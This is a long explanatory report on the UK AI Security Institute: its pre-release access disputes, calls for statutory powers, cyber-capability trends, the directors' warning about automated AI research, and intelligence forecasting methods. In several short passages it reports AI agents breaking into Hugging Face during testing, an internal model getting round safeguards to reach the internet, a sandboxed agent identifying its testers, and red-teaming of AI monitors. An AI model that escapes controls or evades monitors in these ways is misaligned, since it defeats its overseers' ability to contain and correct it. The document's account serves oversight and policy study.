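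The UK government cited the institute's evaluation of Mythos Preview only about a week after Anthropic announced the model, in the open letter to business leaders that Kendall and Jarvis signed. They wrote that the model was substantially more capable at cyber offence than any the institute had previously assessed. They added the institute's estimate that frontier capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months before. At the new rate, capabilities would increase eightfold in a year, compared with about 2.8 times at the old one. A business leader could reasonably conclude that an annual review of the company's defences was no longer enough.

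De Zoete and Burnikell sent the institute's assessment to Prime Minister Burnham in a letter dated 29 November. He quoted it to a parliamentary committee the next day, The Straits Times reported. He also asked the institute to publish the letter that afternoon, according to the Prime Minister's Office. The public could read the assessment within a day because the Prime Minister wanted it published.

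MPs have sometimes had to wait longer. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to de Zoete, Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, complained that it had asked in July to meet the institute and had heard nothing definite until September. The institute had then offered a date during the party conference recess, when members would be away. Byrne said the committee needed the meeting to finish its inquiry into AI and work.

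### The access dispute of autumn 2026

American restrictions on Anthropic's models were already a concern in Britain before the autumn. In June the US government temporarily barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after learning of a jailbreak, and Anthropic took the models off the world market for several weeks, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which retells a Financial Times report. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords on 16 June that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release.

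MPs saw the June restrictions as a warning. In July the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee said in *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities* that Britain might not be able to count on its allies for access to critical technologies. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the committee, said the country risked having its access cut off "at the whim of its partners". The rules were also unclear to US senators, who asked the administration in August to explain how it decides when to restrict a model, including for foreign nationals (Senator Gillibrand's office, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). That month, according to Minval Politika, the Financial Times reported that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to the newest AI.

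On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for a limited set of American organisations, which did not include the institute. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* called this the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. Unnamed British officials told the Financial Times that they feared a wider protectionist trend. Some suspected that Anthropic was acting at the US government's request, but had no confirmation.

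In the government's public response on 9 September, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said the institute had tested another company's model, GPT-6 Astra, "only last week", before its public release, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*. This showed that at least one leading American developer was still cooperating, but it did not explain why the institute had not received Mythos 5.1.

De Zoete was more direct in a letter to a parliamentary committee that month, writing that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quotes his argument in the same letter that the institute could still test models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps". This was a fair defence, since GPT-6 Astra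 was such a model. It would be weaker if the institute regularly missed one company's best model, because that company's safeguards might have faults that its rivals' do not.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the institute until the US government had tested them. Politico cited two unnamed sources, a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) adds that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the President on cyber security. The senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners.

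A British official, also unnamed, confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The British government said publicly only that the institute continued to work closely with the US government and both companies. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and the White House did not reply to either outlet.

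The request very probably happened, since unnamed officials in both governments described it and nobody denied it. It is less certain that the request explains Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1. When it launched the model, Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad. This implies the government had a say in who received the model, but not that it had told Anthropic to exclude the institute.

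Politico described a rule that American testers go first. This can amount to a ban on British testing before release if the American review lasts until release day, but if the review is short, British testers just start later. The unnamed American official said that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The institute did test GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September, which is consistent with the policy if American testers had already finished with the model.

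On 12 October Narayan, by then AI minister with a seat at the Cabinet table, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He said ministers had spent weeks working with the US government and the companies, at the United Nations and at a gathering hosted by the King in Scotland, to "retain" pre-release access to the most powerful models.

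News reports claimed more than he did. The Press Association's report, published by LBC as *AI breach of UK cyber defences 'likely, if not inevitable', minister warns*, said the announcement reversed a White House ban after lobbying by the minister. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that testing had resumed. But The Indian Express noted that ministers had never confirmed any loss of access beyond Mythos 5.1. The word "retain" also fits poorly with the claim that the institute had lost access and then recovered it.

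Narayan's mention of Gemini 4 Argon did not show that the White House had withdrawn its request, because he did not list every model and Politico's report had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, not Google. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so it could still examine a new OpenAI model before release. It is unclear whether the institute ever received Mythos 5.1. Narayan sounded cautious about how long the arrangement would last, and said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

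### Should developers have a legal duty to give access?

The House of Commons committee that Byrne chairs, now called the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, makes the most detailed case for a legal duty in its report, *Guardrails for Growth*. According to the Society for Computers & Law's summary, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session and identifies ten gaps in Britain's safeguards. One gap is that no public body has a statutory power to access models.

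Developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but the evidence it received showed that companies set different safety thresholds and decide for themselves whether their models meet them. Independent evaluators have no guaranteed access to the models. The committee also heard that some models are impossible to recall reliably once people have copied them widely, which makes a check before release more valuable than one afterwards.

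Under the committee's plan, ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, and the institute would supply the technical evidence. A separate regulator would enforce the rules and could require independent checks of a company's safety claims, pause high-risk training, and delay or prohibit a release. Access alone would not enable the institute to act on what it learned. With the regulator's powers, the government could have overruled OpenAI on GPT-5.5 if it had judged the risk too high.

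Ministers have given a fairly consistent reason for not legislating. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, Feryal Clark, a junior minister, replied for Kyle's department that existing expert regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. Asked in April 2026 about independent safety checks before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive capabilities, Narayan similarly said that AI is a general-purpose technology, so the "vast majority" of systems should be regulated at the point of use.

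This reasoning works well for a bank that uses AI to assess loans, because a financial regulator already supervises the bank. It works much less well for a criminal who uses a model to break into a hospital's network, since criminals have no such regulator. Narayan's "vast majority" also allows for exceptions, and the few models that can carry out a whole cyberattack are obvious candidates.

In May, an MP asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were enough. In his reply, Narayan also cited new powers to make unregulated chatbots subject to requirements on illegal content, according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2026). Those powers would not require a developer to hand over an unreleased model.

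A better argument for the voluntary scheme is that companies may share more when they cooperate willingly. A law can require a company to deliver a model, but it is harder to write one that makes its engineers share early checkpoints or explain where they think the safeguards are weak. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described the institute as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grew louder. The committee's separate regulator would help, because the institute would not itself punish anyone. But companies would still know that the regulator might act on the institute's findings, so some loss of candour seems likely.

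A British law would also have limited reach. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, and most developers would probably comply to keep their British customers. But Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 in Britain, so that condition would not have applied. If the American government forbade a company to share a model, the company might obey and give up British sales for a time. A legal duty would therefore help the institute much more with a reluctant developer than with an American ban. To address the risk of a ban, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called for a realistic plan for British capabilities in AI.

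The same committee questioned the voluntary approach after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Onwurah asked Narayan in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether he was considering new statutory requirements. She also asked which rules obliged companies to report such incidents, and how confident he was in the developers' own testing. She saw a clear conflict of interest in Matt Clifford's plan to take a lobbying role at Anthropic while still chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it related to AI. Clifford had represented the Prime Minister in preparing the Bletchley summit. Onwurah asked for a reply by 18 September and said she intended to publish it, but no reply appears to be public.

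In October, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was still struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address. Four days later Narayan announced amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would cover how serious AI incidents and near misses are identified and reported, and ensure that serious incidents could be properly reviewed. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks welcomed the focus on reporting but warned against heavy-handed regulation. Neal Swaelens, who runs another security company, said the value of mandatory reporting would depend on which organisations it covered and how the law defined an incident. The government would learn from these reports what had gone wrong, but the reporting rules would not give the institute a right to test a model beforehand.

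By then the largest developers were publicly asking for rules. In evidence to Byrne's committee, Anthropic wrote that the industry alone should not govern the technology and that "governments must set the rules", while OpenAI said democratic governments must ultimately determine the rules and safeguards. Neither company committed in these passages to supporting a British right of access, so they may agree with the committee on less than their statements suggest.

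At the end of November Burnham was still relying on persuasion. He offered the companies the institute's help and asked them to be transparent. He wants the G20 countries to agree at their 2027 summit that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage their risks, although he acknowledged that the world could not wait until then to act. Byrne's committee also wants an international agreement that covers access to models, but it insists that the negotiations must not delay safeguards at home.

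## What can tests of single models not show, and how does the institute look further ahead?

Even with a legal right to test every model, the institute could not work out from its results alone how dangerous AI is to the country. A test supplies one term in a longer sum. For cyberattacks, a crude version of the sum would be:

successful attacks per year = groups that try × attempts per group × share of attempts that succeed

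The institute measures something like the last term, the share of attempts that succeed, on a simulated network. Suppose it established that this share was exactly 30 per cent, but nobody knew whether 10 groups or 100 would try. The estimated number of successful attacks would still be uncertain by a factor of ten, and running the test more times would not reduce that uncertainty.

### From a test result to a national risk

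The institute's own staff play the attacker in its tests. The institute stressed that it had tested Mythos Preview in controlled conditions, with explicit instructions and access provided, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. Real attackers have to want to attack Britain and must first obtain a capable model.

Better testing could show roughly how many people might be able to attack a hospital with an AI model's help. An uplift study with beginners, for example, measures how much skill an attacker still needs. It can't show how many of those people would try. To estimate that, the government needs intelligence on criminal gangs and hostile states, and reports of real attacks.

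Those reports are hard to interpret too. In late November 2026 a cyberattack forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Burnham said the attack's speed and nature suggested that AI tools had enabled it, but the investigation was still going on. One would expect an AI agent to attack quickly, but a well-prepared human team with ordinary automated tools can too.

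The institute can measure how quickly a dangerous ability spreads much more directly, because it can give open-weight models the same tasks as closed ones. The AI Security Institute now estimates that open models are four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, down from its earlier estimate of six to ten months. In the summer of 2026, the institute and its American counterpart jointly tested Kimi K3, a leading open-weight model, and found that the model trailed the leading closed American models on cyber ability.

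The delay can shorten without open models catching up in ability, since the leading models have also been improving faster. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every eight months, a lead of six to ten months means that the leaders can handle tasks 1.7 to 2.4 times as long. If it doubles every 4.7 months, a lead of four to seven months means tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. The difference in ability may therefore have stayed about the same while the time available to prepare has shrunk. Tests cannot predict whether developers will keep giving their best models away, or whether somebody will steal a closed one. Judging this requires evidence about companies' business plans and security, and about foreign governments' intentions.

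The government could also learn more about defenders from tests than it does now. The institute already works with the NCSC on using frontier models for defence, and it could put a working security team on a cyber range to see whether the team stops the model. But a result from one good team wouldn't show how many hospitals and councils have a similar team. After the attack on the pensions department, Burnham asked for a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would also require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Both measures would produce evidence about defenders that the institute cannot get by testing a model.

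Small effects are the hardest to detect by testing, because each one may be too rare or too slight to notice. Suppose a model gives no harmful answer in n independent runs. Its true rate of harmful answers, p, could still reasonably be as high as the value for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or roughly 3/n. After a thousand such runs, the rate could therefore still be 0.3 per cent. If the public made ten million requests of the kind tested each day, up to 30,000 of them could receive harmful answers. To bring the limit below one in a million, the testers would need about three million runs without a harmful answer.

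More runs could solve that problem, though they would cost more money. They would not help with harms that appear only across many users. A chatbot that shifts each user's opinion very slightly may matter if half the electorate uses it, and a small rise in the quality of scam messages may show up only in national fraud figures. Evidence of such harms has to come from surveys and from crime and economic statistics. Similarly, the Bank of England, which flagged risks from frontier models in late November according to The Straits Times, is better placed than a tester to notice if many banks come to depend on the same model.

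### Models that stay inside the company

Pre-deployment testing examines a model before its public release, but by then its developer may have been using it for some time. Michael Sellitto, who leads Anthropic's policy work in the Asia-Pacific region, told a conference in December 2026 that the leading companies' internal models are sometimes weeks or even a couple of months ahead of what the public knows about. According to Rediff's *Why Anthropic Wants A 'Speed Limit' On AI's Self-Improvement* (2026), he thought these models might pose the gravest dangers because they are the most capable.

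If the length of task that models can complete doubles every five months, a two-month lead means that a company's internal model can complete tasks only about a third longer than its released one can. But the internal model can do harm in ways that the released one can't, because it may work on the company's own systems, write the code for its successor, and run without the filters that customers get.

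A government that looked only at models on sale would have missed three events in 2026. Agents in an internal OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face. In September another internal model got round OpenAI's safeguards and accessed the internet without permission, and the company paused training and evaluation for most of its capable models, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. At the end of November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had helped develop a new algorithm related to lattice-based cryptography, the mathematics behind two major security standards.

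Better testing could close much of this gap, since the same tests work on an internal model if the company hands it over early enough. Sellitto said that risk assessments should cover models that a company keeps internal and models at the start of their training. But testers would also need to know how the company uses the model, what the model can access, and who monitors it. To help with this, Anthropic is working with METR and the consultancy Accenture to place auditors inside the company, much as some supervisors work inside the banks they oversee.

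The institute's Control Red Team has begun to test the monitors that AI companies run on their own agents. It attacks the monitors to see what they miss, and it published early lessons in July 2026. Companies have also begun to publish their own measurements. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *AI #197*, noted that OpenAI had published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested it as a way to track progress. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. It could give outsiders early notice of a jump in general ability, but it would be little help in predicting whether a model will break into a network, and they would have to trust OpenAI's figure.

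### How the Trends Report turns tests into trends

The institute published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, after two years of testing. The report is due to appear regularly, and the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology said it was not meant to make policy recommendations. Its subjects include biology and chemistry, cyber, autonomy and political persuasion. The institute concluded that in biology and chemistry "some of the barriers limiting risky research to trained specialists are eroding", according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

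To find a trend, researchers have to measure old and new models in the same way. The simplest measure is the success rate on a fixed set of tasks. On apprentice-level cyber tasks, for example, the rate rose from under 9 per cent in 2023 to around 50 per cent in 2025. But no model can score more than 100 per cent, so a fixed set of tasks eventually stops showing progress.

The length of a task has no such ceiling. Researchers usually estimate how long a human expert would need for each task, and then find, for each model, the length at which it succeeds at some chosen rate, often half the time. They plot that length against the model's release date. If it grows by the same factor in equal periods, they can calculate a doubling time:

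doubling time = months elapsed / log₂(new length / old length)

If the best model at one date could manage 15-minute tasks and the best model 16 months later could manage one-hour tasks, the length of task that models can manage has doubled twice, or once every eight months. The institute found roughly that rate for some cyber tasks, and Transformer noted that METR had found something similar for software development.

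By February 2026 newer models had brought that estimate below five months, and the strongest models since then have improved even faster, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. The four-month figure in the ministers' April letter fits this trend.

After t months, with a doubling time of d months, the length of task has grown by a factor of 2 to the power t/d. Because the doubling time sits in the exponent, modest changes in it have large effects:

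| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years | Growth in four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 8-fold | 64-fold |
| 4.7 months | 5.9-fold | 34-fold | about 1,190-fold |
| 4 months | 8-fold | 64-fold | about 4,100-fold |

If a model can complete a one-hour task, its successors two years later can complete tasks that take a full working day at the slower rate, or more than four working days if task length doubles every 4.7 months. After four years, the figures are eight working days and over half a working year. Even a 10 per cent error in the 4.7-month estimate would move the two-year increase to anywhere between 25-fold and 51-fold. A minister planning a four-year cyber defence programme can therefore learn very little from the trend beyond its direction.

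The extrapolation assumes that whatever produced the growth will continue, including the supply of chips, money and data. The change from eight months to under five shows that the rate isn't stable. That change came within about three months of the report's publication, too soon for anyone to have checked a two-year projection against events.

Test conditions also have to stay the same. If testers give newer models more computing or better tools, some of the measured growth comes from those changes. Tasks that take an expert a week are expensive to build and time, so the estimates become less reliable for the most capable models. The trend also covers only "some cyber tasks". A model that completes longer tasks in breaking software does not necessarily get better at negotiating with a ransomware victim or choosing a target.

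The trend is still useful. It gave the government good reason to expect much stronger cyber models in 2026 than in 2025, and this expectation proved correct. If the doubling time is between four and eight months, growth over a year is between threefold and eightfold. That range is wide, but it is enough to act on.

### Looking for dangers that no test covers

Researchers can project a trend only for something that somebody has already begun to measure, and the institute's founders wanted it to look further. The UK government wrote in the institute's founding document that it would study current AI and any future developments, so that Britain and the world would not be "caught off guard". This work is called horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of developments that could matter later.

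The AI Security Institute explains in its research agenda that it looks ahead partly by revising its list of risk areas, with advice from the rest of government and national security bodies on emerging risks. This makes sense because an intelligence officer may hear of a criminal gang's new method long before anyone in a laboratory would think to test for it. It also means that the institute's view of the future depends partly on what other people choose to tell it.

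Its researchers also run experiments mainly to find out what could go wrong with testing itself. In April 2026 they put OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, on their research platform. Although they had taken some precautions to keep it from learning where it was, the agent identified the institute by name, worked out who its human operator probably was, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. The team learned early that future models may know a good deal about who is testing them. In another project, researchers are studying how a model's surroundings affect whether it acts against its user's wishes.

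In *AI #197*, thezvi argues that AI will gain abilities people did not consider in advance, and that anyone who says it will only do a fixed list of things is starting from a bad premise. This is a fair objection to any list of risk areas, including the institute's, and a longer list only partly answers it. The institute can at least keep a team free to investigate oddities in test transcripts, which might reveal an ability no one was looking for.

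Most of this work starts with what AI models do and what AI companies are building. The institute looks far less at what hostile states are planning or how labour markets are changing.

### The letter of 29 November

The institute's furthest look ahead so far is the four-page letter that de Zoete and Burnikell sent to Burnham. It is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human involvement. They told him this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months".

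The AI Security Institute published its *Technical primer* for the public on the same day that Burnham's office published the letter. The primer distinguishes full self-improvement, which needs no human intervention, from AI R&D automation, in which companies hand a growing share of research work to AI agents. Agents already write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas, though people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. The concern is a feedback loop in which more capable AI can do more research, and that research can produce more capable AI.

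De Zoete and Burnikell drew on three years of the institute's research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent research organisations, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. In August 2026, Claude did most of the work in 26 per cent of Anthropic's research tasks, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. AI now plays a substantial part in more than 90 per cent of the company's research work, but Anthropic has not yet recorded a fully autonomous process for developing a new model.

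The 26 per cent refers to tasks that Claude leads, meaning that it can complete most of each one "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" while people supervise, according to CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). Those tasks may be the easier ones, so the figure does not show that a quarter of Anthropic's progress comes from Claude.

People also cannot extrapolate the figure as they might a task length, because a share cannot exceed 100 per cent. Sellitto gave the share for March as 3 per cent, which means it doubled about every 1.6 months from March to August. At that pace it would have passed 100 per cent around the time the directors wrote their letter. Growth has to slow at some point, probably well before 100 per cent, because the work people have not yet handed over is likely to be the hardest. Sellitto guessed that, without any intervention, models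 could train the next generation with no human oversight "maybe as early as next year".

OpenAI says that each of its researchers now directs, on average, agents that do the equivalent of nearly six eight-hour working days every day, up from about half a working day at the start of the year. The amount of work has grown roughly twelvefold, but useful results may have grown much less, because the total also includes the work of agents that repeat a failed experiment. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the agents' work in September would have cost about twice as much as the researchers' pay, excluding their shares in the company. OpenAI's own costs may be lower. Even so, a company short of computing power would be unlikely to use so much of it on agents that achieved nothing.

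The directors' argument holds even without full automation. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to let other AI systems do the checking, and an error they miss may affect the next generation of models. This problem is worse if the checkers tend to miss the same errors. Two reviewers who each miss one error in ten will together miss one in a hundred if their mistakes are unrelated, but still one in ten if they miss the same errors, as two copies of the same model easily could.

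They also wrote that "there is no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. This is weaker than saying the techniques will fail, but it is still a serious thing for a government's own experts to tell a prime minister, because a company that goes ahead is relying partly on luck. The primer adds that a speed-up could bring dangerous cyber and biological abilities sooner and outpace work to measure them and develop protections.

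### What the directors were unsure of

De Zoete and Burnikell told Burnham that progress could speed up considerably as early as 2027, because AI companies are using AI to develop their next models, but said they were not certain when this would happen or how large the effect would be. Inc. Russia lists three things from the letter that could slow progress: companies may run short of computing power, they may run short of new training data, and models may remain poor at interpreting ambiguous results without help. The third could matter most for research, where experiments often succeed only in part and somebody has to decide what the results mean.

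They also acknowledged that many of their figures came from the developers' internal estimates. On the day of publication, Anthropic and OpenAI were both calling for limits on AI development, and figures that show rapid automation strengthen that case. They may also impress investors. A company that feared regulation would have reason to play down its progress. The two companies measure different things in different ways, but both report that automation is increasing. It is fairly safe to conclude that automation has grown fast in 2026, though any particular percentage is much less reliable.

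Developers now decide how much danger is acceptable, and outsiders often can't check whether they keep to their own limits. The institute therefore planned to publish draft voluntary standards within weeks, covering how companies monitor their most advanced models, how open they are about automated research, and how they manage risk. These are probably the standards that the Prime Minister's Office promised before the G20 meeting in Miami. If companies followed them, the institute could base its next letter on figures that outsiders had checked. Companies could still decline to be checked, as they can now decline testing.

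Anthropic had already changed its own practice. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. It will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. He said no security incident had prompted the delay. According to Rediff, Amodei himself proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days, roughly four to six times as long as the company's commitment. Fourteen days might be enough to find an obvious fault in a model, but it would do little to slow a process that the directors measured in months.

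### Reactions and doubts

Burnham took the warning seriously, telling MPs that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point and announcing a Cabinet committee on AI the same day, but he added that it was "not all doom". According to Polish Express' *Burnham apeluje o globalne działania dotyczące AI. Sytuacja jest alarmująca*, Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety, told the BBC's *Newsnight* that AI was becoming superhumanly good at hacking. He also said he expected a very large number of hacking incidents in the following year, a prediction that people can check.

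Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactic, thought the government should go further. He told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country, because AI companies were unlikely to open up voluntarily. He wanted outsiders to see what data goes into the models. That would help with some risks, but the letter is mostly about what models do inside the companies after training, so records of how researchers use them would be more relevant.

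Before the letter, Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, had already called the idea that AI will start generating better and better AIs by itself "nonsense" in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*. He pointed out that computer systems have refined themselves in response to feedback for decades without any runaway improvement. To go further, an AI would have to conduct the research, improve its own training and hardware, and test the results exhaustively in the real world.

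Bentley was responding to work on self-improvement in general. In one such experiment, a system called A-Evolve-Training worked on a language model with 30 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, and the model's test scores rose modestly after four rounds. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told CityNews that such efforts had brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps, and that researchers had been using one generation of models to help write the code for the next for years.

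These objections are strong against a sudden explosion of intelligence, because chips take a long time to design and make, and a model cannot speed up a factory very much. The objections are weaker against the directors' more modest argument about oversight, which requires only that agents produce more work than people can review. Thickstun's history also covers years in which AI helped with research, whereas in August 2026 Claude led a quarter of Anthropic's tasks. Nobody yet knows whether that is a larger version of the earlier help or something new.

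Part of the disagreement is over what "recursive self-improvement" means. Some companies use the term for any AI contribution to improving a model, while others mean a fully autonomous process, so two people can disagree about whether it has begun and both be telling the truth. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* examines how to distinguish it from routine AI development and which arrangements call for stronger safeguards. This matters to the institute because a voluntary standard on automated research needs a definition that companies can't evade.

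Experts also start from different assumptions about how AI research works. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, grew out of a July 2025 workshop on how far the automation could go. It sets out the assumptions behind the experts' disagreements and the new evidence that could help to show where it is heading. One useful test would be whether models improve faster as agents do more of the research. If the agents' work increases another twelvefold and new models arrive no faster, Bentley and Thickstun will look right, and the bottleneck will be somewhere else.

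### Is the letter a strategic assessment?

The letter has much of what a strategic assessment needs. It is about where the technology is heading, and de Zoete and Burnikell addressed it to a prime minister who had to decide what to do about AI in general. They also combined different kinds of evidence and said how uncertain they were.

But they assessed only one cause of future risk, the automation of AI research, and only some of its consequences. Press accounts of the letter do not mention whether hostile states could automate their own research, how markets would react, or which British institutions would suffer first. The conclusion that Burnham read out gives no probability. "Could advance faster" could mean a 10 per cent chance or an 80 per cent chance, and a minister would probably prepare differently for each. Without a probability and a date, nobody will be able to tell afterwards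 how good the judgement was.

The directors also had a stake in what they were assessing. Their institute warned about inadequate checks on AI companies, is writing the standards for those checks, and would carry out some of them. The warning may still be right, and few people in government know the technology as well as they do. But this conflict is a good reason for someone with no stake in testing to examine the same evidence and add the government's secret intelligence on the countries and criminals that might use these systems.

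## How do Britain's intelligence assessment and forecasting units judge what AI may bring?

Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) has combined secret intelligence with other evidence since 1936. It brings the heads of the intelligence agencies together with senior officials from departments such as the Foreign Office, the Ministry of Defence and the Treasury. The committee is part of the Cabinet Office, which the institute joined in July 2026. The Joint Intelligence Organisation (JIO) drafts the committee's papers, and Adrian Bird leads both bodies.

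Analysts at the JIO, which has no laboratory, reach judgements by combining secret intelligence with open and technical evidence, a method called all-source assessment. A paper on AI could draw on an intercepted message between hackers, an embassy's report on a foreign laboratory, trade figures for chips, and the institute's test results.

### From sources to an agreed judgement

A paper usually begins with a question from ministers or officials. An analyst collects what the agencies and departments know and writes a draft, which specialists from across government challenge. On the most important subjects, the committee debates the main judgements and agrees the wording that ministers will read.

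Much of the skill lies in deciding how much each source adds. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a criminal gang is building an AI tool to attack hospitals. She then receives a report that is three times as likely to appear if the gang is building the tool as if it is not. This triples the odds to 3 to 4, or a 43 per cent chance. A second, equally strong report would raise them to 9 to 4, or 69 per cent. But if both reports come from the same informant, the second adds nothing. Analysts seldom write out this calculation, but whenever two agencies report the same thing, they have to judge whether the reports share a source.

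The institute's testers can run a model ten more times if the first ten attempts leave them in doubt, but an intelligence analyst can't rerun a foreign government's decision, and the people she studies may be trying to deceive her. Another laboratory with the same model and the same range could check the institute's result, whereas most readers of a JIC paper never see the sources behind it. Unlike testing, intelligence can reveal what people intend to do with a model.

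Officials can also agree on something false, as when the JIC judged in 2002 that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion. Lord Butler's review in 2004 found that the government's public dossier had left out warnings about how thin the intelligence was.

The following year the government created the post of Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), whose team sits within the JIO and sets standards for analysts. There are more than 1,700 intelligence analysts across government, according to the government profile *Joint Intelligence Organisation*. They greatly outnumber the institute's technical staff, but they cover every kind of threat, and the government does not appear to publish how many of them work on AI.

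The *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* require analysts to distinguish judgements based on information from those based only on assumptions. Analysts should include contradictory information where it significantly affects a judgement, and understand what would follow if an assumption proved wrong. According to the *Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment*, these standards apply to everyone in the profession who does all-source work, whatever their department or subject.

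Under these rules, an analyst who extended the institute's trend in AI cyber ability to 2028 would have to label as an assumption that growth will continue at its present rate, and know how much her judgement would change if growth slowed.

### What "likely" commits an analyst to

The government's guidance, *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), has two frameworks for describing doubt. The first is the probability yardstick, a standard set of words in which each term stands for a range of probabilities:

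| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to about 5% |
| Highly unlikely | About 10 to 20% |
| Unlikely | About 25 to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, or probable | About 55 to 75% |
| Highly likely | About 80 to 90% |
| Almost certain | About 95% or more |

An analyst who calls an event "likely" is giving it a chance of about 55 to 75 per cent. If she makes 100 such judgements on unrelated matters, roughly 55 to 75 of the events should happen. If 95 happen, she has been too cautious. One "likely" event that does not happen is very weak evidence against her, because she allowed at least a one in four chance of that.

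The yardstick is most useful where ordinary language misleads. Many people would take a "realistic possibility" to mean a small chance, but analysts use it to mean a nearly even one. The institute's directors used an even vaguer word, "could", when they warned Burnham about losing control of AI. Under the PHIA standards, analysts should explain any probability word they use that isn't in the yardstick.

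Analysts use the same terms for explanations of past events. In October 2026 Burnham told MPs that Iran was "highly likely" to have been behind a recent scare at an airbase in south-western England, according to CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons*. Unlike a forecast with a deadline, a judgement like this may never be proved right or wrong.

The guidance's second framework rates analytical confidence, meaning how sound the basis for a judgement is. An analyst can have high confidence that a fair coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads. The same analyst might also give a sharp acceleration of AI research in 2027 a 50 per cent chance, but with low confidence, because so much of the evidence comes from the companies' own estimates. A minister should treat the two figures differently, since one good piece of new evidence could change the second. The directors' phrase "We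 believe, though remain highly uncertain" could mean that they thought the outcome only moderately probable, or that they thought it very probable on weak evidence.

### Cosmic Bazaar

Most intelligence assessments express probability in words, and nobody outside government can check how often they are right. In April 2020 the government launched an internal website, Cosmic Bazaar, where officials gave numerical probabilities instead. The Economist reported a year later that 1,300 forecasters from 41 departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts. They used public information, and the site ranked them by accuracy. It had 30 to 40 questions open at any time.

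The forecasters had made fewer than eight forecasts each on average, so most of the rankings must have depended a good deal on luck. A smaller group of regular users had made many more, and their records would have been worth studying.

A question suitable for such a site needs a defined event, a deadline and an agreed way of finding the answer. "Will AI transform cybercrime?" lacks all three. A suitable question would be "Will an open-weight model complete 'The Last Ones' at least once in ten attempts by the institute before July 2027?", which the institute could answer by running the test.

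The government has published little about Cosmic Bazaar since then. It is unclear whether officials still use it or ever used it much for questions about AI.

### How to score a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy in forecasting is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For a question with a yes or no answer, its simplest form is:

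score = (p − o)²

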